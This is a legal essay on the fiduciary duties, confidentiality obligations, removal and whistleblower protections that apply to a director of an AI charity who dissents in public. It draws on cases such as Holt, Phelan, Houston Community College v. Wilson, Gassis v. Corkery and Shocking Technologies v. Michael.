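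Both sides of an argument about public criticism could quote that standard. Before a share exchange in 1985, 80 percent of the Kirby foundation's assets were stock in one company, of which Fred was chairman. A charity that mainly owns shares in an AI company would depend on one company's stock in a similar way. If a director's article lowers the value of the shares, her colleagues can say that she has endangered assets she had a duty to protect. She can answer that the charity holds the shares to serve its goals, which Walsh listed first, though he did not say which duty takes priority when the two conflict.

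"Palpable and identifiable" is also a demanding test for her to meet. Releasing a model after a serious debate about its risks would probably not meet it, though stopping all safety testing at a charity founded to make AI safe might. The wording of the purpose also matters. The Kirby foundation could support religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational work, so almost any grant would have served its purposes. OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity is closer to those broad purposes than to "establish and operate a hospital," and a judge would have trouble identifying when the board had abandoned it.

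The ousted siblings could ask a court to review Fred's conduct, but only for harm to the foundation or personal benefit to him and his family, not for the loss of their own seats. Walsh also repeated an older rule that a fiduciary may not profit personally from confidential information, even if the organization loses nothing. A safety director who sold the inside story of her board would face liability under that rule even if her account were true and the charity were unharmed.

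Courts defer to a board on the assumption that its directors are doing their job. At Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington, the treasurer left large sums in accounts that paid little or no interest, often at banks with ties to the trustees. One checking account grew to nearly $1 million. The hospital created finance and investment committees in 1960, but neither met until 1971. The trustees testified that they routinely approved the treasurer's recommendations. Several said that he treated suggestions as interference, and none of them insisted.

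In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries* (1974), a group of patients sued a hospital's trustees. Judge Gesell applied the standard for business directors, which is easier to meet than the one for trustees, but still found that all five trustees who remained in the case had breached their duty to supervise. He ordered the board to adopt a written investment policy and required every new trustee to read his opinion. For five years, any patient could also inspect an annual audit that listed the hospital's dealings with trustees' banks. He did not remove the five trustees or make them pay damages.

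The Sibley case is about directors who keep quiet. It has little to do with obedience, since nobody accused the trustees of changing the hospital's purpose. If a forceful chief executive brushes aside questions about safety tests and a director on the safety committee lets it go for years, she may be in breach herself. Gesell expected the trustees to insist on answers within the board.

### Three trustees against twenty-three

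*Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) is the closest of these cases to a safety director's situation. The college had trained osteopaths in California since 1914. According to the complaint, osteopathy was a distinct school of medicine that emphasized the muscles, the skeleton, and treatment by manipulation. In May 1961 most of the trustees resolved to carry out an agreement between the state's medical and osteopathic associations. The college would drop "osteopathic" from its name and seek approval as an ordinary medical school. It soon became the California College of Medicine.

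Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop the other 23. The attorney general had reviewed the change and decided not to act, and had not authorized the three to sue. The trial court dismissed the case without hearing evidence, partly because it thought the three had no standing.

The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in an opinion by Justice Traynor. The statutes required the attorney general to enforce charitable purposes, but they did not bar others from doing so. He might never hear of the wrongdoing, or might be too busy to act unless the public was suffering serious harm. People usually fear that letting more people sue will expose charities to harassing lawsuits, but Traynor thought this hardly applied to suits by trustees, who are few and have the job of running the charity. The attorney general would have to be a party to any such suit, so he could still speak for the public.

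Traynor also argued from private trusts, where one trustee can sue another to stop a breach even though the beneficiaries could sue themselves. The case for allowing such suits is stronger in a charity, he reasoned, because its beneficiaries generally cannot sue. The majority trustees argued that they were not trustees, only employees of a corporation that held the assets. Traynor answered that they alone were responsible for administering those assets and were fiduciaries whatever their title.

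The attorney general had defended his inaction by saying that the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest." The court called this test "clearly incorrect." A charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also do good. A board therefore cannot answer a complaint about its purpose by listing the benefits of its new plan. This argument is much weaker when the purpose is very broad, because a purpose such as the benefit of humanity is hard to tell apart from the public interest.

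The court also looked beyond the literal words of the articles, which described an osteopathic college teaching "all branches of learning" related to health. The majority trustees relied on that phrase to justify teaching ordinary medicine. Traynor read it in light of the complaint's allegations about the college's history and fundraising. On that reading, the college could teach ordinary medicine only as far as it helped to train osteopaths. An AI charity's old fundraising appeals and public promises could be similarly useful evidence, and a director can quote them in an article without revealing anything confidential.

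The three trustees had also asked for a declaration, a ruling that states the parties' rights and duties without ordering anyone to do anything. The court held that they were entitled to one on what the college's purposes were and whether the majority's conduct would conflict with them. So in California, a board's own reading of its purpose is not necessarily final. A safety director who has lost a vote can ask a judge what the purpose requires if she has a real dispute about its meaning, not just a different estimate of the risks.

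Justice McComb dissented, arguing that a majority of the board manages a corporation and that the legislature had given only the attorney general the power to correct a charity's departures from its purpose. A California appeals court had said the same about the attorney general in 1954, and lawyers and their clients had presumably relied on that decision for ten years. His point about majorities has some appeal, because a board cannot easily run anything if every lost vote can become a lawsuit. But Traynor's ruling covers threatened breaches of trust, which are a small share of what boards vote on. It also put California in line with what Traynor described as the prevailing view in other states.

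In *Holt*, the court assumed that the allegations were true because no trial had taken place. It did not find that the 23 trustees had done anything wrong, and it left for trial whether the new teaching would really change the college. It did not consider the doctrine that lets courts alter a charitable purpose in some circumstances. It expressly declined to decide whether minority directors of a business company could sue, so a director who sits only on the board of an AI company, and not on the board of the charity above it, cannot rely on *Holt*.

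The court did not address criticism in newspapers either. But a lawsuit is a form of public criticism. The three trustees filed a complaint accusing 23 colleagues of diverting a charity's assets, and reporters can normally read complaints. It would be odd if a director could lawfully make that accusation in a complaint but was disloyal simply for repeating it elsewhere.

An opponent can fairly reply that a court offers protections a newspaper does not. A judge can seal confidential documents and dismiss a weak claim, and the other directors can answer in the same proceeding, in which the attorney general also takes part. *Holt* therefore helps her more in answering the charge that open dissent is disloyal than in justifying where she chose to dissent.

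### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, left its board in 2018. In *Musk v. Altman*, he claimed, among other things, that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning to profit. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, but that outcome is a poor guide to what a sitting director may do or say.

The plaintiff in a claim of this kind has to sue in time and show that the charity held the money in trust for a particular purpose and that the defendants departed from that purpose. A jury that rejects the claim on timing, or because the gifts carried no special conditions, does not have to decide whether the directors were faithful to the mission. Even a jury that finds no breach settles the matter only for the parties and on the evidence before it. A verdict does not create a rule for other courts as Traynor's opinion did.

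Musk's position also differed from that of the *Holt* trustees, who were still on the board when they sued. The court let them sue mainly because they had a continuing duty to look after the college's assets. A current director of OpenAI's charity who sued over its purpose could rely on the same duty, and Musk's defeat would not prevent her from suing. His suit concerned what OpenAI did with its assets and structure, so the verdict leaves open whether a sitting director may criticize the organization in public.

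## Court rulings and disputes over trustees who criticized in public

Courts have rarely ruled on whether a sitting director may criticize her organization in public. Four decisions come closest. Two concern elected trustees of community colleges, one a bishop whom a charity voted off its board, and one an investor on the board of a startup. None involves a private charity's director who took a dispute about its mission to the press. In 2006, Scovell looked for rulings on a related question, whether a director is disloyal if she reveals nonpublic information and nobody profits from it, and found none.

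Most such disputes probably end before a judge sees them, so they create no precedent. In *Removing Board Members*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises trade associations to start with a private conversation, because a director who realizes a removal vote is likely will often resign. Some of the firm's clients have announced such a departure in a single sentence.

### Censure on public boards

Elizabeth Phelan had been a trustee of Laramie County Community College in Wyoming since it opened in 1968. In August 1998 she and all the other trustees voted to renovate the campus and to ask local voters for a property tax to pay for it. On November 2, the day before the public vote, she ran a newspaper advertisement that identified her as a trustee and urged people to reject the tax. She also stated in it that enrollment had dropped 15 percent, which the board called false. The tax passed, but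 by much less than the trustees had expected.

In December the board censured Phelan under its code of ethics. In the code, trustees promised to vote their honest convictions and "thereafter to abide by and uphold the final majority decision of the Board." Phelan had voted for the code three times. She sued, arguing that the censure had damaged her reputation and so punished her for speech that the First Amendment protects.

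A federal appeals court ruled against Phelan in *Phelan v. Laramie County Community College Board of Trustees* (2000). Judge Tacha agreed that the Constitution protected the advertisement but held that the censure had not infringed Phelan's rights, because it carried no penalty. Phelan could still vote, speak at meetings and talk to the public, and she had said she would do the same thing again. The trial judge had weighed her interest in speaking against the college's interest in running efficiently, as courts do when a public agency disciplines an employee. Tacha rejected that method because Phelan was not the college's employee and held the same position as the colleagues who had censured her.

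Scovell cites the case as an example of courts upholding rules that require board members to support the board's decisions. That is true only in a narrow sense. Tacha found the policy constitutional because the board had used it merely to express an opinion and to ask Phelan to stop. She did not decide whether the college could have enforced the promise by taking away some of Phelan's functions. She even cited a 1997 ruling about a county ambulance district, which recognized that limits on an elected official's participation do affect her free-speech rights. (The American Civil Liberties Union considered its own limits on criticism by directors in 2006 and dropped them.)

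Phelan also made her colleagues' case against her easier to make. Trustees who had heard her vote for the plan could fairly feel misled, although someone can consistently let people vote on a tax and hope that they reject it. She used her title and gave a figure that the board disputed. A safety director gives her colleagues much less to censure if she votes against releasing a model, writes in her own name and gets her numbers right.

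In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled on the censure of a more combative trustee, David Wilson, who joined the board of the Houston Community College System in 2013. He soon began to complain of a "pay to play" culture and objected to a $45 million deal to set up a college in Qatar, among other things, according to Howe's *College board's censure of one of its members didn't violate First Amendment*. He sued the college and some of his colleagues, arranged automated phone calls against some of them, and hired a private investigator to prove that another did not live in the district she represented. In 2018 the board censured him for conduct it called "not only inappropriate, but reprehensible." It also made him ineligible for board offices and travel reimbursement, according to Bricker Graydon's *Supreme Court finds censuring a board member didn't violate First Amendment*.

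In *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022), Justice Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court that the censure gave Wilson no claim. He reasoned that elected representatives should expect some criticism of their public service, that the censure was itself speech by Wilson's colleagues, and that it had not stopped Wilson from doing his job. Vile notes in an encyclopedia entry on the case that Gorsuch thought politicians should settle such disputes through "argument and counterargument."

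In *Houston Community College System v. Wilson*, the Court ruled only on a "purely verbal censure" and did not decide whether the board could also bar Wilson from offices and reimbursement. It treated older cases as different because they concerned exclusion from office. In one of them, *Bond v. Floyd* (1966), Georgia's legislature had refused to seat Julian Bond over his statements about the Vietnam War. FIRE had filed a brief in *Wilson* that took no side on censure itself but asked the Court to limit its ruling expressly to elected political bodies.

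Wilson did not claim that the resolution was defamatory. A director of a private charity could still sue for defamation if a censure falsely accused her of something damaging, such as a leak.

### Why the First Amendment does not bind a private charity's board

Phelan and Wilson could make constitutional claims because their colleges were government bodies. The First Amendment restricts the federal government, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that restriction to states and local bodies such as public colleges. Phelan sued under a federal statute that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while exercising state power.

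The directors of a private charity do not exercise state power, even though a state chartered it and the government exempts it from tax. The same is true of an AI company's directors. If directors of either vote a colleague off the board because of a newspaper article, she has no First Amendment claim against them, however important the article's subject. She would have one only if the government caused her removal, for example if an official threatened the organization until it removed her.

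Her protection therefore has to come from the organization's governing documents, state corporate law and the other directors' fiduciary duties. Whistleblower statutes are a separate matter, since they mainly cover reports to the authorities. A private board can act against a critic in ways that a public board might not be allowed to, such as taking her off the committee that reviews safety tests. At a public college, that would raise the question that Tacha and Gorsuch left open, but at a charity it is usually an ordinary decision about committee membership. A safety director might mind losing her seat far more than a reprimand, because she may learn most of what she knows about the tests from that committee.

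The two censure rulings are still useful by analogy. If a verbal reprimand does not injure an elected trustee whom the Constitution protects, a charity's director will have trouble showing that one injures her. But the Court treated the censure as a response to Wilson's speech, and a board that adopts this view should hesitate to call a director's public criticism disloyal.

### The removal of Bishop Gassis

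Macram Max Gassis, the Catholic bishop of El Obeid in Sudan, helped found a Delaware charity in 1999. It bore his name for many years and raised more than $25 million. He chaired the board but spent his time in Sudan directing the relief work and took little part in running the organization.

Around 2010 the other directors began to fund projects outside the Nuba Mountains, the region that mattered most to him. About 90 percent of the money still went to projects he had chosen, but he thought the charity was departing from its purpose. The majority thought he was aggressive, spent donors' money extravagantly, and regarded the charity as his personal property. One of his allies on the board had said that when he retired, the charity should close and give him its remaining assets.

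In May 2011, at the first annual election in years, the majority voted 4 to 3 not to re-elect one of the bishop's allies, and the following year it dropped another. At the 2012 meeting, the bishop opened with a psalm about people who plot and lie, then spent more than an hour criticizing the board and its executive director. In August 2013, six of the eight directors voted to remove him. Their resolution stated that "a public dispute of any kind" between him and the charity would serve neither side nor the people it helped.

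In *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), Vice Chancellor Glasscock first checked whether the vote had followed the charity's own rules. By default, the members of a Delaware charity can remove its directors, but the other directors cannot. Potter Anderson points out that this charity had opted out of that rule in its certificate of incorporation. Its bylaws let two-thirds of the directors remove an elected director "with or without cause."

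The bishop relied on another bylaw, which named him chairman until his "retirement or resignation." Glasscock answered that this bylaw protected his chairmanship but not his seat on the board, and that a majority of directors could repeal it anyway. A safety director whose seat depends on a bylaw has the same problem if her colleagues can amend it on their own. She is safer if amending it requires the consent of someone outside the board.

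Glasscock considered whether the directors had acted unfairly despite following the rules. The bishop said they had removed him in retaliation for demanding to see the charity's books and records. The evidence, including the bishop's own account, showed that they had been planning for his departure since May 2011, long before he made that demand. Glasscock applied the standard from the Kirby case and found no "palpable threat" to the charity's purpose. Under the certificate, which mentioned the Nuba Mountains, that purpose was "not limited to" helping people there. He also found no self-interest behind the vote.

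Glasscock left it to the directors to decide whether the bishop was worth keeping. The bishop's name attracted donors, and the charity risked losing the use of it. Glasscock called weighing that risk "precisely the type of business decision the board is charged with making." He thought the majority's conduct was "far from transparent," but that did not invalidate the vote. The directors owed their duties to the people the charity helped, not to the bishop as a colleague.

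The bishop had criticized the board in meetings and emails, so Glasscock did not have to consider public criticism. The ruling is still discouraging for a public critic. If personality and policy conflicts justify removing a director, a majority could use the same grounds to remove one who writes hostile articles. She could claim retaliation, but Glasscock rejected the bishop's retaliation claim on the facts and added that the bylaws did not require a cause. He did not say whether proof of retaliation would have changed the result.

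If a board removed a safety director a week after an accurate article, it would at least not have the two years of planning that helped the bishop's opponents. She would still have to persuade the judge that wanting to be rid of a public critic is an improper motive. The majority would say that it only wanted a board that could work together, and most judges would probably accept that unless she could show that the majority was protecting itself. She would have a better case if the majority removed her as part of abandoning the charity's purpose, for example if the charter required outside tests of every model and the majority voted her out to cancel them. A judge might find a palpable threat in that case, but might simply order the tests to continue and leave her off the board.

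The bishop also waited too long to defend his allies. He and one of them objected to the 2011 election by email, but neither went to court before the next annual meeting. The bishop sued in September 2013, about two weeks before his removal took effect. By the time Glasscock ruled, the bishop was no longer a director, an officer or a member, so he lacked standing under the Delaware statute to contest the earlier votes. The California Supreme Court, by contrast, let Turner continue her lawsuit after she lost her seat.

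### Who can remove a director, and for what

In most states that follow the Revised Model Nonprofit Corporation Act, whoever elected a director can remove her with or without cause, according to ArentFox Schiff. Many organizations make removal harder in their bylaws, for instance by requiring more than a simple majority or by listing the permitted grounds. One association could remove a director only for a serious violation of its code of conduct. ArentFox Schiff thinks such rules restrict boards too much, but a safety director might want one in place before she accepts the seat.

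She should also find out who elects her. If the other directors do, they can usually remove her too. If an outside body or a particular class of stockholders does, the other directors may only be able to censure her or ask whoever elected her to replace her.

The firm advises boards to give a director written notice of the accusations and time to respond. It also recommends recording a reason even when the bylaws require none, because courts are then more likely to apply the business judgment rule. Boards often cite conduct "materially detrimental to the association's mission," a phrase that an angry majority could try to apply to a critical article. At a charity, though, the director could reply that an article may hurt revenue without hurting the mission.

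One of the firm's clients removed a director for publishing confidential board deliberations on social media. The former director threatened to sue and tried to rally the members online, but the board successfully defended its decision. The firm names nobody and works for boards, so this is only one side's account. Some organizations have since made it a presumptive cause for removal to reveal what directors said in a closed session.

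### The dissident director of Shocking Technologies

The fullest judicial discussion of what a dissenting director may say comes from a business dispute at Shocking Technologies, a small San Jose company developing materials to protect electronic devices from static electricity. The company had less than $300,000 in revenue in 2011 and was running out of cash. That summer, the chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, asked for 1.25 million stock options, twice as many as he had received the year before. Simon Michael, an investor who had been on the board since 2009, objected.

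When the other directors supported Kosowsky, Michael concluded that Kosowsky controlled them. Michael wanted a second board seat for a group of later investors, who had supplied about 60 percent of the company's capital but chose only one of its six directors. A second seat would also have given Michael more power.

In November 2011 he called a stockholders' meeting and told the other investors that Kosowsky dominated the board and that management lacked accountability and was alienating important partners. He also privately lobbied Littelfuse, a maker of electrical components and the only investor likely to rescue the company. Littelfuse held warrants, rights to buy more shares, that would bring the company $3 million if Littelfuse used them by December 5.

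Michael told Littelfuse's representative, Paul Dickinson, that the company had no other likely source of money and urged him to use that leverage to get better terms. In an email to another investor, Michael had described a "big Stick" approach and predicted that Kosowsky would compromise "to keep the company funded." Littelfuse exercised its warrants anyway, and the company sued Michael.

In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (2012), which the Delaware Court of Chancery later vacated, Vice Chancellor Noble ruled that Michael had breached his duty of loyalty by trying to block money the company needed to survive and by giving confidential information to a party bargaining against it. Noble did not think Michael had acted mainly in bad faith, but wrote that even completely selfless motives might not have mattered, because serious harm to the company was foreseeable. A safety director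 who leaks information to an investor would probably also claim good motives, and on this reasoning they would not excuse her.

Noble ruled that the open criticism, unlike the leak, was not a breach of loyalty, though it may well have cost the company more. Littelfuse had been considering a further investment of perhaps $10 million to $15 million. After the stockholders' meeting, Dickinson decided against it for the time being because he saw Michael as a distraction. Noble accepted that dissension discourages investors and called this an unfortunate consequence of the debate. He also wrote that criticism of a board's majority "does not necessarily equate with criticism of the corporation and its mission."

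This is the best judicial answer to the argument that a director is disloyal whenever her criticism costs the organization money. But Michael was speaking to stockholders, who owned the company and so had a direct interest in how the board ran it. Noble expressly recognized a dissenter's freedom to share her concerns with stockholders, but he did not discuss criticism in newspapers. A charity has no stockholders, so its director can argue that the public is the nearest equivalent because the charity exists to serve it. That seems reasonable, but the public is a much larger audience than an investor meeting, and it includes the charity's competitors and opponents.

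The company's survival also mattered more in this case than it would for a charity. Noble thought it obvious that finding enough cash to survive was in the company's best interests. A director who serves only on a charity's board could argue that the charity's purpose comes first. If she also sits on the board of the charity's AI company, she has a duty of loyalty to that company too. If she showed a hesitant investor unpublished test results, hoping that a lack of money would slow the company down, her conduct would look very much like Michael's.

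The information Michael leaked did not reveal any wrongdoing, so Morris James, in *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty*, considers the decision a limited precedent. If Michael had exposed a fraud, Noble would have faced a harder question.

The company won very little. Noble awarded it no damages because the leak had not materially affected Littelfuse's investments. By the time Littelfuse invested another $10 million in April 2012, on terms that favored Littelfuse, it had learned on its own how weak the company was. Noble also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, partly because a majority could use the threat of such fees "to intimidate the inconvenient and annoying director into silence."

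The company had also asked the court to remove Michael from the board. Noble dismissed that claim in April 2012, according to Potter Anderson's summary of the earlier ruling in *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, but did not decide whether the court can ever remove a director outside the procedure in Delaware's statute. A majority that cannot vote out a dissenting director may therefore have trouble getting a judge to remove them.

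The Court of Chancery vacated the loyalty decision on May 29, 2015, under a rule that lets it set aside its own judgments, according to a later update to Delaware Litigation's *No damages proven for breach of fiduciary duty by director* (2012). A court can vacate a judgment for reasons unrelated to its reasoning, so this does not show that Noble drew the line in the wrong place, but the decision no longer binds anyone. A lawyer can still cite it to show how one Delaware judge thought about dissent, but not as a standing judgment that Michael was disloyal.

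### What the directors said and what it cost them

| What the director said | Director | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in an advertisement signed as trustee, with a disputed figure | Phelan | Censure | No violation of her free-speech rights |
| Public accusations, lawsuits and automated calls | Wilson | Censure, loss of eligibility for offices and travel reimbursement | No claim over the censure; the other penalties left undecided |
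| Criticism in meetings and emails | Gassis | Removal by two-thirds of the board | Removal valid |
| Open criticism at a stockholders' meeting | Michael | Lawsuit by the company | Not disloyal (decision later vacated) |
| Confidential information given to an investor, with advice to use it | Michael | Lawsuit by the company | Disloyal, but no damages or legal fees (decision later vacated) |
| Confidential deliberations posted on social media | Unnamed client's director, described by ArentFox Schiff | Removal | No reported ruling |

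No court in these cases ordered a director to pay damages for what they had said. The only finding of disloyalty depended on a leak and an attempt to cut off the company's money. Directors were censured for their opinions, but no judge called those opinions a breach of duty, though in the two college cases nobody had asked the court to decide that.

The consequences for these directors depended mainly on who controlled their seats, and those who spoke most aggressively did not fare worst. Wilson sued his colleagues and hired an investigator, but voters had elected him, and the board could only censure him and withhold some privileges. Voters had also elected Phelan, and Michael's own investment fund had chosen him for the board. The bishop mostly complained in meetings, but he lost his seat because his colleagues could remove him with a two-thirds vote.

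## Rules on confidentiality and on reporting to regulators

Simon Michael openly criticized his colleagues and leaked confidential information to an investor, but a judge called him disloyal only for the leak. A safety director can avoid most confidentiality restrictions by keeping to public facts. But she learns much of what she knows about safety, such as unpublished test results, only because she sits on the board. Whether she may share that information depends largely on who receives it.

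### What a director has to keep confidential

Delaware's corporation statute does not mention a duty of confidentiality. Wisinski (2021), in *Board Confidentiality and Communications*, derives it from the duty of loyalty and calls the case law sparse. Her main example of a breach is *Hollinger International Inc. v. Black* (2004), in which a director who was also the controlling stockholder learned about the company's plans in its strategic review, then used the information for his own benefit to negotiate a secret sale of his holding company.

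Giving a reporter a safety evaluation for no personal gain differs from giving an illegal insider tip. The corporate lawyers Katz and McIntosh note that investors and commentators disagree about whether leaks other than illegal tips are a problem at all, but a director would be rash to rely on that disagreement. In a 2005 case about executive pay at the Walt Disney Company, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that a board's preliminary deliberations should generally stay private, because publishing them would discourage frank discussion. The case concerned a stockholder's demand for records, but a director who repeats her colleagues' remarks to a newspaper can discourage frank discussion just as much.

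Scovell would apply the duty to all nonpublic information, including the opinions of executives and hired experts. For California nonprofits, Nonprofit Law Blog's *Duty of Loyalty* lists trade secrets, donor lists, certain personal records, lawyers' advice and anything a contract makes confidential. It adds that board discussions "should often also be treated as confidential." At an AI company, the duty would probably cover a draft safety evaluation, legal advice on publishing it, and a colleague's suggestion to shorten it.

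Because the law is vague, the board's own policy matters a good deal. Wisinski recommends a policy that defines confidential information broadly, binds former directors too, and has narrow exceptions, such as when the law requires disclosure or the entire board authorizes it. A safety director should read such exceptions closely before she joins. The law may allow her to report a concern about a model without requiring her to, so a voluntary letter to a regulator could violate the policy. A court might refuse to enforce the policy against her, but an explicit exception for reports to regulators would be better.

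She may also want to talk to whoever appointed her. Delaware courts generally let a stockholder see what its representative on the board sees, if everyone understands that the director has that role. Scovell would let a city official on a museum's board report to the city, as long as the city keeps the information confidential. A safety director appointed by an outside body could claim the same freedom. Her claim is weaker at a charity if Aprill and Horwitz are right that she is not a delegate, so she should get written permission before sharing anything.

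A for-profit company can do little about a director who leaks. Delaware directors cannot remove a colleague, so they may have to wait for the next election and decline to renominate her. Lawsuits are rare, though General Motors sued a former director in 2020, accusing him of leaking to a rival. The investor Bill Ackman outraged his fellow directors at the retailer J.C. Penney by disclosing the board's deliberations in 2013, according to the law firm Akin Gump, and soon quit the board. A charity may have more power over a leaker, since its directors can sometimes vote a colleague out. Scovell thinks a breach of confidentiality should be reasonable grounds for removal, partly because the damages would be hard to calculate.

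### Scovell's proposal

Scovell's proposal covers disclosure but not opinions on public information, such as criticism of a position the board has announced. She writes that a duty of confidentiality "is not an obligation to support or agree" with the board.

She admits that disclosure and opinion can be hard to tell apart. A director who writes that her board "ignored warnings" about a model expresses an opinion, but also discloses that someone warned the board.

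Scovell uses invented cases to show the harm that leaks can do. In one, a charity is negotiating privately with a city for a site, and an outvoted director tells the press where it is. The neighbors object and the city withdraws. In another, a new finance chief finds lax accounting and gives the audit committee a timetable for correcting it. A director who dislikes the chief executive tells the press about the problems but not the timetable. Something like the second case could easily happen at an AI company, where testers look for faults in a model so that engineers can fix them before its release. Scovell worries most about the effect on later reviews, which staff may conduct less candidly or keep from most of the board.

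Her main example on the other side is the scandal at United Way, a large American charity. A minority of directors kept asking for an investigation into matters such as expenses and hiring. The board's president first dismissed the allegations, then appointed a committee of supporters to oversee the audit. The board acted only after newspapers revealed that management had long had a report confirming some of the allegations. A court later convicted the former executive director of misappropriating $1.5 million. The other directors did not re-elect the ones who had asked questions.

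Scovell concludes that a director should have an absolute duty to keep confidential information from the media and the general public. The director should be free to take nonpublic information to the attorney general or another regulator, but only after telling the board about her disagreement and trying to resolve it there. She can have her dissent recorded in the minutes, ask for more deliberation, and request independent legal advice at the organization's expense. Scovell would involve a regulator because dissenting directors are often right but also often wrong, so someone else should judge whether the public needs to know.

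This rule is sensible when a board may have broken the law, but much less satisfactory when a lawful decision betrays the mission. In another of Scovell's examples, an organization that defends free speech agrees to screen its employees against a federal watch list so that it can raise money through a government program. Some directors find this incompatible with the mission, but the board does not reverse the decision, and the organization backs out only after the press reports it. An attorney general would probably have had no grounds to intervene. If every director had followed Scovell's rule and no one else had talked, the screening might well have continued.

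A safety director could easily face a similar choice, because a company may be able to release a poorly tested model without breaking any law. Scovell accepts this outcome because she thinks a board that deliberates properly is entitled to make lawful mistakes, and a minority should not use the press to overturn them. She concedes that criticizing a final decision does less damage than leaking while the board is still deliberating.

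### The American Law Institute's draft and final text

The American Law Institute's draft, which Scovell discusses, was more permissive. Section 340(b) required a director to protect information that she knew, or had reason to know, was confidential, unless the charity's own rules provided otherwise. She could give it in good faith to the attorney general, another regulator or a court if she reasonably believed this was appropriate "to prevent, mitigate or remedy harm to the charity."

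That exception required harm to the charity, but not a violation of law. A model that helps criminals may harm strangers while the charity that controls its maker grows richer, so a safety director would have to argue that defeating the charity's purpose harms the charity.

The drafters wrote in a comment that "no definitive approach to media contacts can be articulated." They left the director to decide whether to speak to the press, but said she should act in accordance with her duties to the charity, usually after consulting independent counsel. This gave directors only limited freedom, but Scovell thought it was enough to make confidentiality useless, because an executive could not predict which director would use it.

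The loyalty standard in the finished Restatement of 2021, as quoted by Nonprofit Law Blog, mentions neither regulators nor the media. It ties the charity's interests to its purposes, which helps a safety director when the harm falls on strangers. It helps her less if she goes to the press, because she can no longer point to a sentence that contemplates disclosure to the media. She would have to show that giving confidential information to a newspaper, when a regulator was available, was a reasonable way to serve the charity's purposes.

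### The ACLU's proposed ban on criticism

Scovell wrote her paper a few months after a dispute at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends free speech. In 2005 two of its directors, Wendy Kaminer and Michael Meyers, publicly criticized its reported data mining of information on members and donors. Kaminer later wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*How the ACLU lost its bearings*) that they were threatened with suspension or removal until a New York Times reporter began asking about it. The board then set up a committee on directors' rights and responsibilities. Kaminer believed the committee was meant to keep critics like her in line, while the ACLU said it wanted to improve its governance.

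The committee, headed by the law professor Lawrence Hamermesh, reported in May 2006. It proposed that a director may disagree with an ACLU policy "but may not criticize the ACLU board or staff." It also proposed that she should not publicly highlight her disagreement, especially if doing so would cast doubt on the integrity of the board's process. The committee had backed the plan 9 to 1, according to The New York Sun's *ACLU Dumps Plan To Quiet Board*, although its members insisted that these were only guidelines.

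A lawyer in the New York attorney general's office informally warned the ACLU's executive committee not to adopt a proposal to limit board members' speech. Gerald Rosenberg, who headed the office's charities bureau, would not discuss the proposal directly but said he would be concerned if any nonprofit restricted its board's ability to speak about internal policies, according to JURIST's *New York AG office warns ACLU not to limit board members’ speech* (2006).

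The executive committee did not pass the warning on before the full board debated the proposal on June 17. One of its members, Michael Pheneger, told The New York Sun that they had argued at length about whether to do so, and that they knew a Times reporter would be in the room (*For ACLU's Anthony Romero, These Should Be Best Times*). Kaminer thought the warning would have ended the debate.

By then the proposal had also angered donors and editorial writers, who called it hypocritical, according to JURIST's *ACLU drops proposal to limit board members' speech* (2006). In July the committee withdrew the disputed passages. The ACLU (2006) explained that many directors and staff members feared a "chilling effect" on dissent, which would contradict the organization's principles. In the same statement, its president, Nadine Strossen, said that no board can function unless its members keep sensitive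 matters confidential. The ACLU thus dropped the ban on criticism but still expected confidentiality, much as Scovell would recommend.

An AI charity could adopt a similar ban with less embarrassment, because free speech is not its mission. Rosenberg's remark is therefore more useful to a safety director than the rest of the episode, since he was speaking of nonprofits generally. But it was an informal comment by one state's official, and no court tested it. Dissenters also still risked losing their seats after the withdrawal. According to The New York Sun's *ACLU Votes Out Another Board Member Who Clashed With Leaders*, the board later voted out John Brittain, who told the paper that he had probably been "purged" because of the controversy.

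### Which whistleblower laws cover directors

Whistleblower laws often protect only workers, because an employer can punish them by firing them, but New York's law for nonprofits covers more people. Under section 715-b, as reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Whistleblower policy* (2019), a nonprofit with at least 20 employees and more than $1 million in annual revenue must adopt a policy against retaliation. The policy must protect any "director, officer, key person, employee or volunteer" who reports misconduct in good faith. The subject of a complaint may not attend the board's deliberations or vote on the complaint.

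The protection covers reports of conduct that is illegal, fraudulent or "in violation of any adopted policy of the corporation." The last category could matter a great deal to a safety director, because if her charity has adopted a rule that outsiders must test every model before release, she can report a skipped test even if no law required it. But the section is about reports made through a nonprofit's own procedures and doesn't mention newspapers. It is also unclear whether declining to re-elect a director counts as retaliation under the section.

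New York's attorney general enforced the section against the National Rifle Association (NRA). In the New York Supreme Court's *Verdict Sheet* (2024), the trial judge asked jurors whether the NRA had lacked a proper policy, and whether it had failed to evaluate complaints or allowed retaliation against any of eight people, including Oliver North, a board member and former NRA president. The jury found that the NRA had violated the whistleblower law, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) named North among those who had raised concerns. The jurors also had to decide whether North's contract with the firm Ackerman McQueen was a related party transaction, a deal in which an insider has a financial interest, so a director who reports her colleagues can expect scrutiny of her own dealings.

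She may not be able to enforce the section herself. It does not expressly allow private lawsuits, although a state appellate court let employees bring them (Durand, *New York Appellate Court Recognizes Private Right of Action for Nonprofit Employees*, 2021). Lawyers Alliance, in *New NY Court Decision Increases Risk of Liability* (2021), warned nonprofits to take the risk of such lawsuits seriously. A director who is not an employee might still have to rely on the attorney general. The New York law would ordinarily not cover the director of a Delaware charity based in California.

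California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. It protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not protect a director who is not an employee. Protected employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act.

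SB 53 requires large developers to let the employees it protects report anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A safety director may therefore read a warning from an engineer whom the act protects, but have no similar protection if she takes it to the attorney general herself.

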